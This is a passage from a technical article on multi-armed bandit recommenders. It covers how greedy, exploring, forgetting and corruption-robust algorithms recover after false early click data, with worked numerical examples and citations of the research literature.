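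The proof that the learner can fail for ever relies on two unlucky events. First, the starting records for all the other items happen to look as they would in the decoy world. Second, the average for the item that is best in the decoy world stays close to its true rate for ever, so the learner never switches to another item. The two events involve different items and are independent, and each has a positive probability, so both can happen together, though the probability may be tiny. Its guaranteed minimum falls exponentially as K/Γ² grows, so the theorem shows that permanent failure is possible but not that it is common. The 10% for A and B in the table is a better indication of what can happen with little data.

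The greedy rule's successes are due mostly to the problem being self-identifiable. Any method succeeds on such a problem if it stops showing an item once the data establish that the item is inferior. Self-identifiable problems are also unusual. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every case of several standard models, even though those models share information between options.

One of these models assumes that reward follows a curve with a single peak. Suppose a site is choosing how much of each page to fill with video. The true reward for a share a is 0.50 − (a − 0.6)², so the best share is 60%. A false curve, 0.49 − (a − 0.5)², peaks at 50%, where both curves predict a reward of 0.49. A site that settles there gets the reward it expects and loses 0.01 per page. Another false curve peaks at 30%, where it predicts the true reward of 0.41. A site stuck there loses 0.09 per page,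 nine times as much. The pricing failures work in much the same way, with a price in place of the share of video.

### When varied users replace exploration

The main way a greedy learner can correct an error is through differences among its users. An item that doesn't suit one visitor may suit another, so the system still shows it to someone, even without an exploration step. If the model shares what it learns across users and items, those reactions also improve its estimates for everyone else.

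Suppose the model predicts a click rate by adding two effects, whose true values are 0.5 if the item matches the visitor's interests and 0.1 if the item is new. Bad early data makes it estimate the second effect as −0.3. The system now avoids new items whenever it has an older one that matches. But for some visitors, the only matching items are new, so the system shows them those. The predicted click rate is 20%, and the actual rate is 60%. This data corrects the estimate, and the system starts showing new items to other visitors again.

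This works if the predictions are a weighted sum of features, the features vary independently from item to item, and each item's features vary enough between visitors to reveal every weight. Slivkins and colleagues proved that no decoy exists under these conditions. Kannan and colleagues (2018) and Bastani and colleagues (2021) had already shown that greedy learning can work when users vary. In the version with random variation in the features, regret grows roughly as √T/σ over T rounds, where σ measures the size of that variation, so halving the variation doubles the guaranteed limit on losses.

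Variation among users doesn't correct an error about a feature that only one item has. Suppose a music service has one recording of sea shanties, and bad early data give the feature "sea shanty" a strongly negative weight. Listeners' reactions to jazz and rock contain no information about that weight, however much their tastes vary. The system would have to play the shanties to correct the weight, but it doesn't play them because the weight is so low. Slivkins and colleagues proved that a decoy can exist in this situation even if the neglected item is the best choice for every user.

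This matters because large recommenders deliberately give each item such private features, in the form of its own embedding. User profiles have a similar weakness. Other people's reactions can improve the shared weights, but they can't show that a particular listener never liked the songs a child played on her speaker.

Weaker sharing doesn't help much either. If the model assumes only that similar users react similarly to similar items, decoys are common again, however varied the users are, because data about one region limit what is possible nearby but leave distant regions open. Slivkins and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which some settings needed exploration and others did well without it.

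Greedy learners can also do well when the catalogue contains a very large number of nearly optimal items. A music recommender may then permanently stop recommending some excellent songs, but it finds others about as good. Listeners hardly notice the difference, though this doesn't help the musicians whose songs it dropped.

### When the starting data are false

All these theorems assume that the starting data are genuine. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that the first reviews might come from influencers or paid reviewers, but their mathematics still treats each review as a random draw from the product's true rate. The learner fails in these results because the early draws are unlucky, but faulty or fraudulent data can cause the same failure without bad luck.

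The failure results also apply when the data are false, and failure becomes more likely. The decoy proof needs two strokes of bad luck, and false data supply the first, leaving only the second to chance. Suppose A has 60 honest clicks in 100 showings and B has 50 in 100, which is typical for their true rates. A greedy learner would show A. Adding 50 false non-clicks to A's record cuts its estimate to 60 out of 150, or 40%, so the learner switches to B. It can return to A only if B's running average falls to 40%, and the chance that this ever happens is below 1 in 3,000.

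Slivkins and colleagues state that a greedy learner succeeds on a self-identifiable problem "with any warm-up data". The data can contain any number of starting records, spread over the items in any way, but each recorded reward must be a real draw from that item's reward distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover falsified rewards.

Their method of proof nevertheless suggests that honest data eventually outweigh a fixed number of false records. The learner compares worlds by their squared errors. Rates and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one false record can shift the comparison between two worlds by at most 1. Each honest showing of an item adds, on average, at least Γ² to the error of any world with a wrong rate for that item, relative to the true world. C false records should therefore cause at most about C/Γ² extra showings of an inferior item. If the possible rates are whole percentages,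 so that Γ is 0.01, then 50 false records could in principle cause 500,000 extra showings.

The delay is often much shorter. Suppose the site that knows the rates of A and B add up to 110% starts with 50 false non-clicks for A and no other records. The best-fitting rate for B is then as high as possible. After n honest showings of B, that rate is about (55 + 0.5n) / (50 + n). After 550 showings it falls to 55%, where A and B would be equal, and the system goes back to A without any exploration. The same 50 records kept A out for ever when the site knew nothing about the total.

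That recovery depends on the site's knowledge being correct. Suppose it wrongly believes that the two click rates add up to 95%. The false non-clicks lead it to show B, and it correctly learns from real clicks that B's rate is 50%. It then infers that A's rate is 45% and stays with B for good. If it had started with A, it would have found a rate of 60%, inferred 35% for B and stayed with A. When the site is wrong about how the items are related, the item it settles on again depends on the starting data.

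## How long recovery takes with exploration and forgetting

A learner that keeps exploring never permanently stops showing an item, so it eventually learns that item A is better than item B. How long this takes depends on the exploration rule. Under a greedy learner, the 50 false non-clicks keep A out forever. They keep it out for about 5,000 showings under one standard exploration rule and for more than two quadrillion under another.

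In all the calculations below, the true click rates of A and B are again 60% and 50%, and A's only records at the start are n false non-clicks caused by a fault. All later records are accurate, and B's estimate has already settled at 50%. Responses to B reveal nothing about A. The results describe the average path, so individual runs will differ.

### Random exploration

The simplest rule, ε-greedy, shows a randomly chosen item with probability ε and otherwise shows the item with the highest average. If ε is 10% and there are two items, A gets half of the random showings, or one in twenty of all showings. As before, A needs five honest records to outweigh each false non-click. Its average therefore passes 50% after 5n honest showings, which takes about 100n showings in total, or 5,000 for n = 50 and 20,000 for n = 200. For n = 50, the recovery time in a single run is typically within about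 1,600 showings of the 5,000 average. A shop that makes a thousand recommendations a day would then recover in about five days.

Recovery takes longer with a bigger catalogue because the items share the random showings. With 10,000 items, A gets one in every 100,000 showings, so outweighing the same 50 false records takes 25 million showings in total.

Random exploration also keeps losing clicks after A has recovered. One showing in twenty still goes to B, which loses about 5,000 clicks per million showings. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of showings if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of showings so far. Their schedule requires a lower limit for the gap between the best item and the next best. If the operator knows that the gap is at least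 10 percentage points, the formula sets ε to about 1,000/t. The first thousand showings are then all random, and A recovers from 50 false non-clicks after about 500 showings.

If the operator guesses wrong and sets ε to 20/t, A's random showings by step t number about 10 + 10 ln(t/20), and they don't reach the necessary 250 until t is about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>. In simulations with honest data, Auer and colleagues also found that setting this parameter too low made the loss grow in proportion to the number of showings.

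### Upper confidence bounds

UCB1, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section, ranks each item by its average plus a bonus. For an item with n<sub>j</sub> records at step t, the bonus is

√(2 ln t / n<sub>j</sub>).

An item's bonus shrinks each time the system shows the item and grows slowly otherwise. The step count t includes every record, even the false ones, and all the honest records so far belong to B. With n = 50, A's total at step 1,000 (estimated reward plus bonus) is 0 + 0.53, and B's is 0.50 + 0.12, so the system keeps showing B. Near step 3,400, both totals are about 0.57, and the system tries A again.

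After that, A recovers quickly. An uncorrupted showing raises A's average by about 0.012 and lowers its bonus by about 0.006, so on average A's total rises and the system shows A again. About 250 such showings bring A's average level with B's. Bad luck can interrupt the run; for instance, if the first visitor doesn't click, the system goes back to B for about 300 showings.

The wait for the first retry grows much faster than the damage. Once B has a long record, its bonus is negligible, so A's bonus has to reach 0.5, which happens when t is about e<sup>n/8</sup>. Every five or six extra false records therefore double the wait. For n = 200, the first retry comes near step 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>. A platform with a billion showings a day would reach that step in about ten weeks, but the shop would need almost 200,000 years. If the visitor doesn't click on that retry, the next one comes nearly ten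 billion showings later.

This is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, which assumes accurate records. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected loss with two items after t showings is at most 8 ln t / Δ plus a small constant. With the gap Δ at 0.1, that allows a loss of about 2,000 clicks over the first 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> showings, but the 200 false records led to a loss of about seven billion clicks. With accurate records, an item with a 60% click rate would produce 200 non-clicks in a row less than once in 10<sup>79</sup> attempts.

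### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate. Each time it chooses an item to show, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the item with the highest value. An item's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it has the highest click rate.

If the system starts by assigning equal probability to every click rate for A, then after n non-clicks the probability that A's rate is above one half is (1/2)<sup>n+1</sup>. With B settled at 50%, this is also A's chance of getting the next showing, so the average wait is 2<sup>n+1</sup> showings. The wait is about 2,000 showings after ten false non-clicks, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> after fifty (some 6,000 years at a billion showings a day), and about 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> after 200.

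Banihashem and colleagues count both UCB1 and Thompson sampling among the methods that explore enough to avoid the greedy learner's failures, and both do well with accurate data. They respond so differently to the fault because UCB1's bonus keeps growing regardless of A's record, whereas Thompson sampling treats the false non-clicks as real. Fifty real non-clicks and no clicks would be overwhelming evidence against A.

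When the damage is milder, Thompson sampling recovers faster than ε-greedy rather than slower. Suppose the corrupted record shows 20 clicks in 50 showings, an apparent click rate of 40% for A. The probability that A's true rate is above 50% is then about 8%, and Thompson sampling retries A after 12 or 13 showings on average. A needs only 50 uncorrupted showings to catch up with B, which takes roughly 230 showings overall with Thompson sampling and about 1,000 with ε-greedy.

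The rival's click rate also affects recovery time, because non-clicks are weaker evidence against an item when most showings end without a click. If A's true rate were 6% and B's 5%, then after 200 false non-clicks Thompson sampling would take about 30,000 showings to retry A, and UCB1 about 300. ε-greedy would still need 20,000 showings to recover, because the ratio of B's rate to the gap between the two rates hasn't changed.

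### Why forgetting alone doesn't help a greedy learner

Discounting, a common way to forget old data, doesn't by itself make a greedy learner switch back to A. It multiplies the weight of every record by a number slightly below 1 at each step. At 0.999 per step, the 50 false non-clicks count as only 18 after a thousand showings. But A's average is still zero, because it has gone from 0 out of 50 to 0 out of 18. If the record contained some clicks, they would lose weight at the same rate as the non-clicks, and the average would stay the same. A greedy learner chooses by average alone, so it continues to show B.

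A sliding window keeps only the latest records, so A eventually has none. A then gets another chance if the system gives every item without data a trial showing, but it stays out if the system assigns such items an estimate of zero.

Forgetting works when the system also becomes less certain about items it hasn't shown lately, and acts on that uncertainty. Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed two versions of UCB that do this in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Discounted UCB calculates both the average and the bonus from discounted records. With the settings used in their simulations, the bonus is √(2 ln N / N<sub>j</sub>), where N<sub>j</sub> is the discounted number of records for item j and N is the total for all items. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, N can't exceed 1,000.

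Suppose N has reached that ceiling and 200 of it is false non-clicks for A. The system retries A when A's discounted count has fallen to about 36, because A's bonus is then 0.62, equal to B's average plus B's bonus. The count takes about 1,700 showings to fall from 200 to 36, compared with a wait of 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> showings under ordinary UCB1. About 165 accurately recorded showings of A in a row would then bring its average up to B's. Doubling the number of false records adds about 700 showings to the wait, as long as they fit under the ceiling.

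Sliding-window UCB with a window of 1,000 showings keeps each record at full weight for 1,000 showings and then drops it. All the false records are therefore gone after another 1,000 showings, whether there were 50 or 200. An item with no records gets an unlimited bonus, so the system has to try A by then at the latest.

Thompson sampling can forget too. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) widens the distribution for items the system doesn't show and narrows it for the item it shows. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a version that moves each distribution slightly back towards a default at every step. If the default treats all click rates as equally likely and the distribution moves 0.1% of the way back at each step, A has a 50% chance of a retry within about 2,000 showings for n = 50, and within about 3,400 for n = 200.

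| Rule | n = 50 | n = 200 | Counted until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with or without discounting | Never | Never | First retry |
| ε-greedy, 10% random, two items | 5,000 | 20,000 | A's average passes B's |
| UCB1 | 3,400 | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | First retry |
| Thompson sampling, all rates equally likely at first | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> | First retry |
| The same, moving 0.1% back to the default per step | 2,000 | 3,400 | Even chance of a retry |
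| Discounted UCB, 0.999 per step | 330 | 1,700 | First retry |
| Sliding-window UCB, 1,000 showings | At most 1,000 | At most 1,000 | First retry |

### The price of forgetting

A system that forgets bad data also forgets good data. Suppose discounted UCB has correctly put A first. B's count keeps fading, so its bonus grows and the system has to test B again. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the two totals balance when B gets about a quarter of all showings. The system then loses about 25,000 clicks per million showings for as long as it runs. Ordinary UCB1 is guaranteed to lose no more than about 1,100 clicks in the first million showings.

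Longer memory wastes fewer showings but delays recovery. With a retention factor of 0.9999 per step, B's share of showings falls to about 9%, but the wait for recovery after 200 false non-clicks rises from 1,700 showings to about 11,600.

Garivier and Moulines studied items whose true click rates change suddenly. A fault that ends gives the learner the same kind of data, because A's recorded click rate is 0% until the engineers fix the fault and 60% afterwards. Garivier and Moulines proved that no rule can do very well both when rates are stable and when they change. Ignoring constants, a rule whose expected loss is R clicks over T showings of a stable problem must lose at least T/R clicks on some problem with a change. A rule whose loss grows only logarithmically when nothing changes can therefore lose on the order of T / log T clicks when something does.

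An operator who knows how many changes to expect can use the theory to estimate how much to forget. For one change in a million showings, the formulas give a discount of 0.99975 per step or a window of about 7,400 showings. But operators seldom know in advance how often faults will occur, and a discount chosen for one fault a year will make recovery slow if three occur in a month.

Garivier and Moulines also simulated a case in which an item looked too good rather than too bad. Three items had reward rates of 50%, 30% and 40%. The third item's rate jumped to 90% at step 3,000 and fell back to 40% at step 5,000. UCB1 responded to the rise very quickly, because it had shown the third item so rarely that the item's bonus was large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first item, because after about 2,000 showings at 90%, the third item needs roughly 8,000 more at 40% before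 its average drops to 50%. The simulation ended at step 10,000, only 5,000 steps after the fall. The two forgetting versions adapted much sooner. All the records in this simulation were genuine, but 2,000 inflated ones would have the same effect.

### Starting from a wrong belief

For Thompson sampling, learning from good data after a fault is the same as starting with a wrong belief. Mathematical results about wrong starting beliefs therefore apply to this kind of damage, even though they weren't developed for corrupted data.

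*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a learner with two items and two possible worlds. It proves that if the learner initially gives the true world a small probability p, the learner's regret over T showings is at most of the order of √(T/p), provided that no single record can change its beliefs too much. Making p a hundred times smaller raises this limit tenfold. The paper also constructs cases in which the regret is that large. In these cases, one item has the same rate in both worlds, so showing it doesn't help the learner tell which world it is in, as with the decoys in the previous section.

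To see how false records affect p, suppose B's click rate is fixed at 50% and the learner starts with equal probabilities for A's rate being 60%, the true value, or 40%. Each false non-click multiplies the odds against 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so after 50 of them the odds are about 640 million to one. Thompson sampling shows A with the probability it assigns to the 60% rate, so the first retry takes about 640 million showings on average.

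The proof uses the fact that, with honest data, the average of 1/p across many runs never changes, where p is the probability assigned to the truth. This average starts at 2 if the two worlds are equally likely, so p can drop to 1% in no more than 2% of runs, however long they last. Twelve false non-clicks are enough to push p below 1% every time.

Over a very long run, a belief that gives the truth any probability at all may be good enough. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that many systems don't have that long. A news site may get to make only a few recommendations to a new visitor before the visitor leaves. For H recommendations, they proved that a wrong starting belief costs Thompson sampling at most

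2H² × d × B

in expected reward. B is the largest possible difference between the items' true rates, and d measures the distance between the wrong belief and the right one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the worst case, no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

With five recommendations, d = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most half a click, so a small error in the starting belief does little harm in a short session. But fifty false non-clicks put the belief about A at a distance of about 0.91 from one that treats all rates as equally likely. The formula's upper limit on the loss is then 45 clicks, which is no help because five recommendations can lose at most five.

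If every new visitor's session starts from the same wrong belief, the error harms each session, because no single session is long enough to correct it. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest exploring during the first several sessions, combining the results to estimate the right starting belief, and starting later sessions from that estimate.

### What exploration is worth on a large platform

Exploration often looks like a bad choice in a standard A/B test, where a company gives two random groups of users different versions of a system and compares how they behave. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can miss the benefit. Users in the exploring group immediately see more weak recommendations. When their reactions help the system discover a good video, it can recommend that video to the other group as well, so the comparison includes the harm from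 weak recommendations but misses much of the gain.

The Google researchers ran their experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. They split both the users and the videos into groups, so that 5% of users, for example, saw only their own 5% of the catalogue. One group had the existing system, without explicit exploration. The other reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots after a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers measured how it performed from then on.

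With reserved slots, 119% more videos received over 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000 rose by 48%, and the number that passed ten million rose by 54%. The existing system had evidently been missing many videos that could attract a large audience, even with no known fault or attack.

To test whether users benefit from the larger choice, Su and colleagues hid random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They also trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from one that didn't, then used both to recommend videos in the same way. The model trained on exploration data satisfied users more, and its lead was still growing after three months.

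These percentages come from artificially small markets, which may behave differently from the whole platform. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) tested this on a live service by giving two groups of users the same recommender, but one group could see posts from only 10% of creators and the other from 70%. The 10% group engaged less with new and under-explored posts. The gap was largest in the number of posts users watched to the end, while simple views hardly differed.

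Exploration can increase clicks within a week. *DEGR* (2026) ran a seven-day test of a system that reorders recommendations on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD. The system raised a measure of users' click-through rate by 1.22% with a rule that promotes varied exploration, and by 0.72% without it. A week is too short to show much of the long-term effect that Su and colleagues measured.

None of these tests planted false data, so they don't measure recovery time. The design of the reserved slots suggests that they could correct false non-clicks more easily than false clicks. A video with 50 false non-clicks can still qualify as little-watched because it has gained no positive reactions, whereas false clicks would use up its allowance early. Even a video that qualifies may not be shown, because the usual ranking model still chooses among the candidates, and its estimates may contain the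 error.

Su and colleagues also tested a form of Thompson sampling that works with a neural network. It draws each video's score from a range around the network's prediction, and the range is meant to be wider where the system has less data. The number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks. The range was wider for new and unpopular videos but hardly wider for users with little history, so the method increases exploration of little-known videos more than exploration for little-known users.

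This method calculates the width of the range from the features of the users and videos in the log, not from how the users reacted. Fifty false non-clicks therefore narrow the range exactly as much as fifty accurate records of the same users and videos would, while training on them lowers the prediction.

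## What robust algorithms guarantee after a limited amount of false data

UCB1 and Thompson sampling can take so long to recover from false data because they treat every record as genuine. Since 2018, researchers have designed learning rules that allow for some false records, even when no one knows which ones are false. They have also proved limits on how much harm a given amount of false data can do.

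### The corruption budget

Most of this research builds on a model from Lykouris and colleagues. At the start of each round, the learner sets a probability of showing each item. Every item then gets a true reward, which is what the visitor would have done on seeing it. An adversary may change any of these rewards, and knows their true values, the learner's probabilities and the whole history. The learner then picks an item at random using its probabilities and sees only that item's reward, which may have been altered. The guarantees cover the worst changes anyone could make, so they also cover changes caused by a software fault.

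The corruption budget C takes the largest change to any item's reward in each round and adds these up:

C = Σ<sub>t</sub> max<sub>a</sub> |recorded reward − true reward|.

Suppose item A again has a true click rate of 60% and item B 50%, and a fault erases every click on A for ten rounds. The fault changes the record only when the visitor would have clicked on A, which is true in about six of those rounds, so C is about 6. This count includes rounds in which the site showed B, because the fault would have falsified A's record if the site had shown A. If the fault also erases clicks on B, C is about 8, because a round adds at most 1 even when the visitor would have clicked on either item.

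### How elimination makes an error permanent

Active arm elimination is the textbook algorithm Lykouris and colleagues had in mind when they described a learner that can never recover. It shows all items in rotation and keeps an average for each, with a margin of error that shrinks as records accumulate. When one item's average exceeds another's by more than their combined margins, the algorithm permanently drops the lower item.

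For a run of 100 million rounds with two items and a 1% risk of error, the margin in the proof is about √(24.4/n) after n showings. With accurate data, the site drops B for good after about 9,800 showings, by which point it has lost about 1,000 clicks.

If a fault erases all of A's clicks from the start, A's average stays at zero while B's is about 50%. The site drops A after showing each item 391 times, which takes fewer than 800 rounds, and loses about ten million clicks over the rest of the run. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the same fault would make the site drop A after 280 showings of each item. The number of showings grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds, so it takes only 40% more false data to cause the same error in a run a thousand times longer.

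This is the clearest case of permanent damage. A greedy learner could return to A if B's average fell far enough, but here no later data can bring A back. An engineer would have to restore it by hand.

### A race between fast and slow layers

If the operator knows an upper limit for C, adding C/n to every margin protects the best item, because C false clicks can shift an average over n records by at most C/n. But wider margins keep inferior items in rotation for longer, even if no fault ever occurs.

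Lykouris and colleagues' main algorithm doesn't require C as an input. It runs about log T copies of active arm elimination, called layers, each with its own records and surviving items. Each round, it randomly picks a layer to choose the item. Layer 1 is used in about half the rounds, layer 2 in a quarter, and each later layer half as often as the one before. The early layers learn fast but receive most of the false data. On average, layer ℓ receives only about C/2<sup>ℓ</sup> of the corruption, so layers with 2<sup>ℓ</sup> above C work with almost clean data.

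When a slow layer drops an item, every faster layer drops it too, but dropping an item from a fast layer doesn't affect the slower ones. If a layer has no items left, the algorithm uses the fastest layer that still has one.

Suppose the fault erases A's clicks for the first 4,000 rounds, so C is about 2,400. Layer 1 wrongly drops A after about 2,600 rounds. By the end of the fault, layer 2 has shown A only 500 times, too few to drop it. Layer 2 keeps comparing the two items, now with accurate data, and drops B after about 140,000 rounds. Layer 1 must then drop B too, which leaves it with no items, so its rounds go to layer 2, which shows A. This ends layer 1's mistake even though layer 1 never received any new data about A.

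The table gives the approximate number of clicks lost over 100 million rounds on the average path, using the margins from the proofs.

| Algorithm | Accurate data | Fault in the first 4,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain elimination | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Margins widened for C = 2,400 | 7,500 | 9,000 |
| Multi-layer race | 16,000 | 23,000 |

Without the fault, the race loses many more clicks than plain elimination, because each layer needs its own data to establish that B is worse. With the fault, it loses almost ten million fewer.

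The general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of the order of

Σ<sub>a</sub> [K × C × log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ<sub>a</sub> × log(KT/δ),

where K is the number of items, the sum covers every item except the best, and Δ<sub>a</sub> is the gap between item a and the best item. The limit grows in proportion to C but only with powers of log T. For a fixed amount of false data, the average loss per round therefore tends to zero.

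### Why some cost is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid all losses from false data. Suppose one item gets a click every time it is shown and the other never does, but an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess between them during those rounds, so it loses about C/2 clicks.

Lykouris and colleagues also proved that if a learner does as well as possible on accurate data, with a loss of order log T / Δ, an adversary can make its loss at least proportional to C, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. On accurate data, such a learner can show the worse of two items only about log T / Δ² times. If the run is divided into stretches, each twice as long as everything before it, the number of stretches is of order log T, so in at least one of them the learner shows the item that looks worse only a few times. The adversary makes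 A, the better item, look worse than B until that stretch begins, then stops. The learner then gets too few accurate results about A to learn that it is better, and shows B for about twice as long as the corruption lasted.

This adversary falsifies only early data, which supports part of the permanence claim. An efficient learner soon stops choosing options that look worse, so early false data can make it abandon a good one. But the proof gives a loss proportional to C, whereas a learner that had abandoned A permanently would have a loss that kept growing in proportion to T.

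### Keeping every item in play

Later algorithms reduce the loss from false data by never dropping items. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm that divides the run into epochs, each much longer than the last. At the start of an epoch, the algorithm estimates the gap between each item and the best one, using only data from the previous epoch. It then shows each item roughly in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)², so even an item with very poor results is shown sometimes in every epoch. False data directly affect only how often items are shown in the next epoch, and in the proof their remaining influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch.

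This reduces the regret to the order of

K × C + Σ<sub>a</sub> (log T / Δ<sub>a</sub>) × log(K log T / δ).

The gaps no longer multiply the loss from corruption. For the 4,000-round fault, the formula gives about 6,300 clicks, compared with 27 million for the multi-layer race, though both figures leave out unknown constant factors. The 27 million limit is very loose. It is more than the site could lose by always showing B, and the race loses only about 23,000 clicks on the average path.

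Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor K could also be removed. An adversary can exploit their algorithm by distorting the estimates so that the next epoch becomes longer. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the epoch lengths in advance and gives the spare showings to the item that did best in the previous epoch. The regret is then of order C, plus terms that don't depend on C.

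Another approach is to store no past records, only each item's current probability of being shown. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) analyse one such rule, SAMBA, in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*. A click on the leading item lowers the other items' probabilities, and a click on any other item raises that item's probability by a fixed fraction α. A false record therefore changes the probabilities once and is not used again.

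If the best item already gets at least half of the showings, undoing corruption of size c takes at most about 4c/Δ more rounds on average. With a gap Δ of 0.1, undoing one erased click takes at most about 40 rounds on average. A fault at the start does more harm because A doesn't yet have a secure lead. With α = 0.05, the value in the simulations, the 4,000-round fault cuts A's probability from 50% to about 1%, and A needs about 28,000 more rounds on average to regain the lead.

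The guarantee requires α to be below Δ/(r − Δ), where r is the best item's click rate. For A and B the limit is 0.2, but if their rates were 51% and 50%, it would be 0.02. With α at 0.05, A's probability would then tend to keep shrinking even after the fault ended. An operator who doesn't know the gap could therefore choose an α too large for recovery to be guaranteed.

### Algorithms built for hostile rewards

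Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) assumes much less about the data. Its loss grows as slowly as theory allows, up to a constant factor, whether rewards are random or an adversary chooses all of them. Like the correction for police patrols, it gives more weight to a result when the item was unlikely to be shown.

*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) gives the usual form of the guarantee for such methods. If the loss on clean data is at most R, the loss with corruption C is of order R + √(C × R). For R = 1,000 and C = 2,400, the second term is about 1,550, which seems smaller than a loss proportional to C.

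The difference arises because these papers measure loss by comparing the learner's rewards with the best item's recorded rewards, so a click that the fault erased from A's record doesn't count as a loss. Hu and Chen note that measuring loss by users' true reactions instead adds a term of order C. The methods need a lot of computation because they solve an optimisation problem in every round. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, one such method took about 29 minutes to run 100,000 rounds, while SAMBA took about two seconds.

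### Ranked lists

Most recommenders show several items at once. In the standard model of a ranked list, the user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item, so the system learns nothing about the items below it. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) studied false data in this setting. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) proposed an algorithm whose regret is of order K × C + K log T / Δ.

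Their algorithm splits an item's records into random blocks, takes the majority result in each block and averages these results. It then corrects this average. With blocks of five, for example, an item with a 60% click rate has a majority of clicks in 68% of blocks, so the algorithm converts 68% back to 60%.

The proof assumes that a block is safe if fewer than half of its records are false, but this is doubtful for yes-or-no data. In a block with three clicks and two non-clicks, a single false record can reverse the majority. If false non-clicks lower an item's recorded rate from 60% to 54%, the corrected estimate will also be about 54%. The algorithm's warm-up may offer more protection. The version that is given C, the maximum number of false records, first shows every item 10C times, so at most a tenth of each item's records are false.

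Ghaffari and colleagues tested the full algorithm, which doesn't require C as an input, on simulated users. They derived click rates from real ratings of 529 restaurants on Yelp, 500 films on MovieLens and 500 artists on LastFM. The recommender made 40,000 lists of ten items. The researchers reversed every observed click and non-click in the opening rounds, up to 25% of the total.

With 5% to 25% of rounds corrupted, the new algorithm had the lowest regret of the five methods on the Yelp and MovieLens data. On LastFM, it was best up to 15%, but an elimination method was slightly better at 20% and above. In a representative set of runs, the new algorithm had 97% lower regret than a similar optimistic algorithm with no protection against corruption.

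Two of the other methods show why a theoretical guarantee isn't enough. One, from the family designed for both random and adversarial rewards, did very well on clean data but performed worst of all the methods when corruption exceeded 5%. No guarantee for that family covers this kind of list. The other method works in epochs. The false data stopped partway through an epoch, but the method kept using its old plan until that epoch ended, even though it was already receiving accurate data.

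The theorem doesn't explain the new algorithm's success either. With 2,000 corrupted rounds and 529 restaurants, the full warm-up would take more than ten million rounds, but the experiment had only 40,000.

### Corruption that stops and corruption that continues

A limited amount of early false data does limited harm to a learner with one of these guarantees. The fourth premise of the permanence claim then fails, because the learning rule itself breaks the feedback loop. But these results depend on the amount of false data, C, staying small compared with the number of rounds.

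Suppose a fault erases one in five clicks on A and never stops. A's recorded click rate settles at 48%, below B's 50%, so a learner that relies on these records will choose B, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for B. C grows by 0.12 per round, faster than the 0.1 clicks per round that the site loses by always showing B, so a limit on lost clicks proportional to C is useless. If the fault erased only one in ten clicks, A's recorded rate would be 54%, and a learner that explores enough would still learn to choose A, however long the fault lasted.

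If the worse fault ends after a million rounds, C stops growing at about 120,000, and the guarantees become useful again if the run is long enough. The length of the recovery depends on how much false data accumulated before the fault ended, so finding a fault quickly also shortens the recovery. The operator can't learn from the algorithms how long it will take, because C remains unknown.

The theory also assumes that each item's true click rate never changes. If a restaurant permanently improves, every later visit counts as corruption relative to its old rate, so C keeps growing. A multi-layer race that had already dropped the restaurant from every layer would never try it again. Even changes that affect all items equally can make ordinary algorithms perform badly. Zimmert and Seldin constructed cases where the rates moved but the gaps between items stayed the same, and both UCB1 and Thompson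 sampling lost almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

Large catalogues are another problem. If a system has 10,000 items and is planned to run for a billion rounds, the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof require a first epoch of about 200 million recommendations, divided equally among all items. Many news stories would be out of date before the second epoch began. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

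The main experiments also lack evidence from live services. Liu and colleagues leave tests on actual systems to future work, and Ghaffari and colleagues simulated their users' clicks. Yandex Music uses fraud and bot filters in production, which keep C small but don't help the model recover from the false records that get through.

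## Whether a neural network can unlearn a bad start

The recommender described so far keeps a simple estimate for each item, and enough accurate records about an item correct its estimate. Large services use neural networks, which can still predict item A's clicks badly after receiving thousands of accurate records about it. Damage could then last even where the third premise of the permanence claim fails, because the network might not learn from later data that contradict the error.

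### Many places to end up

During training, a program calculates how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect the prediction error on a batch of records, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Training is like walking downhill in a landscape where each position is a possible set of weights and the height is the error.

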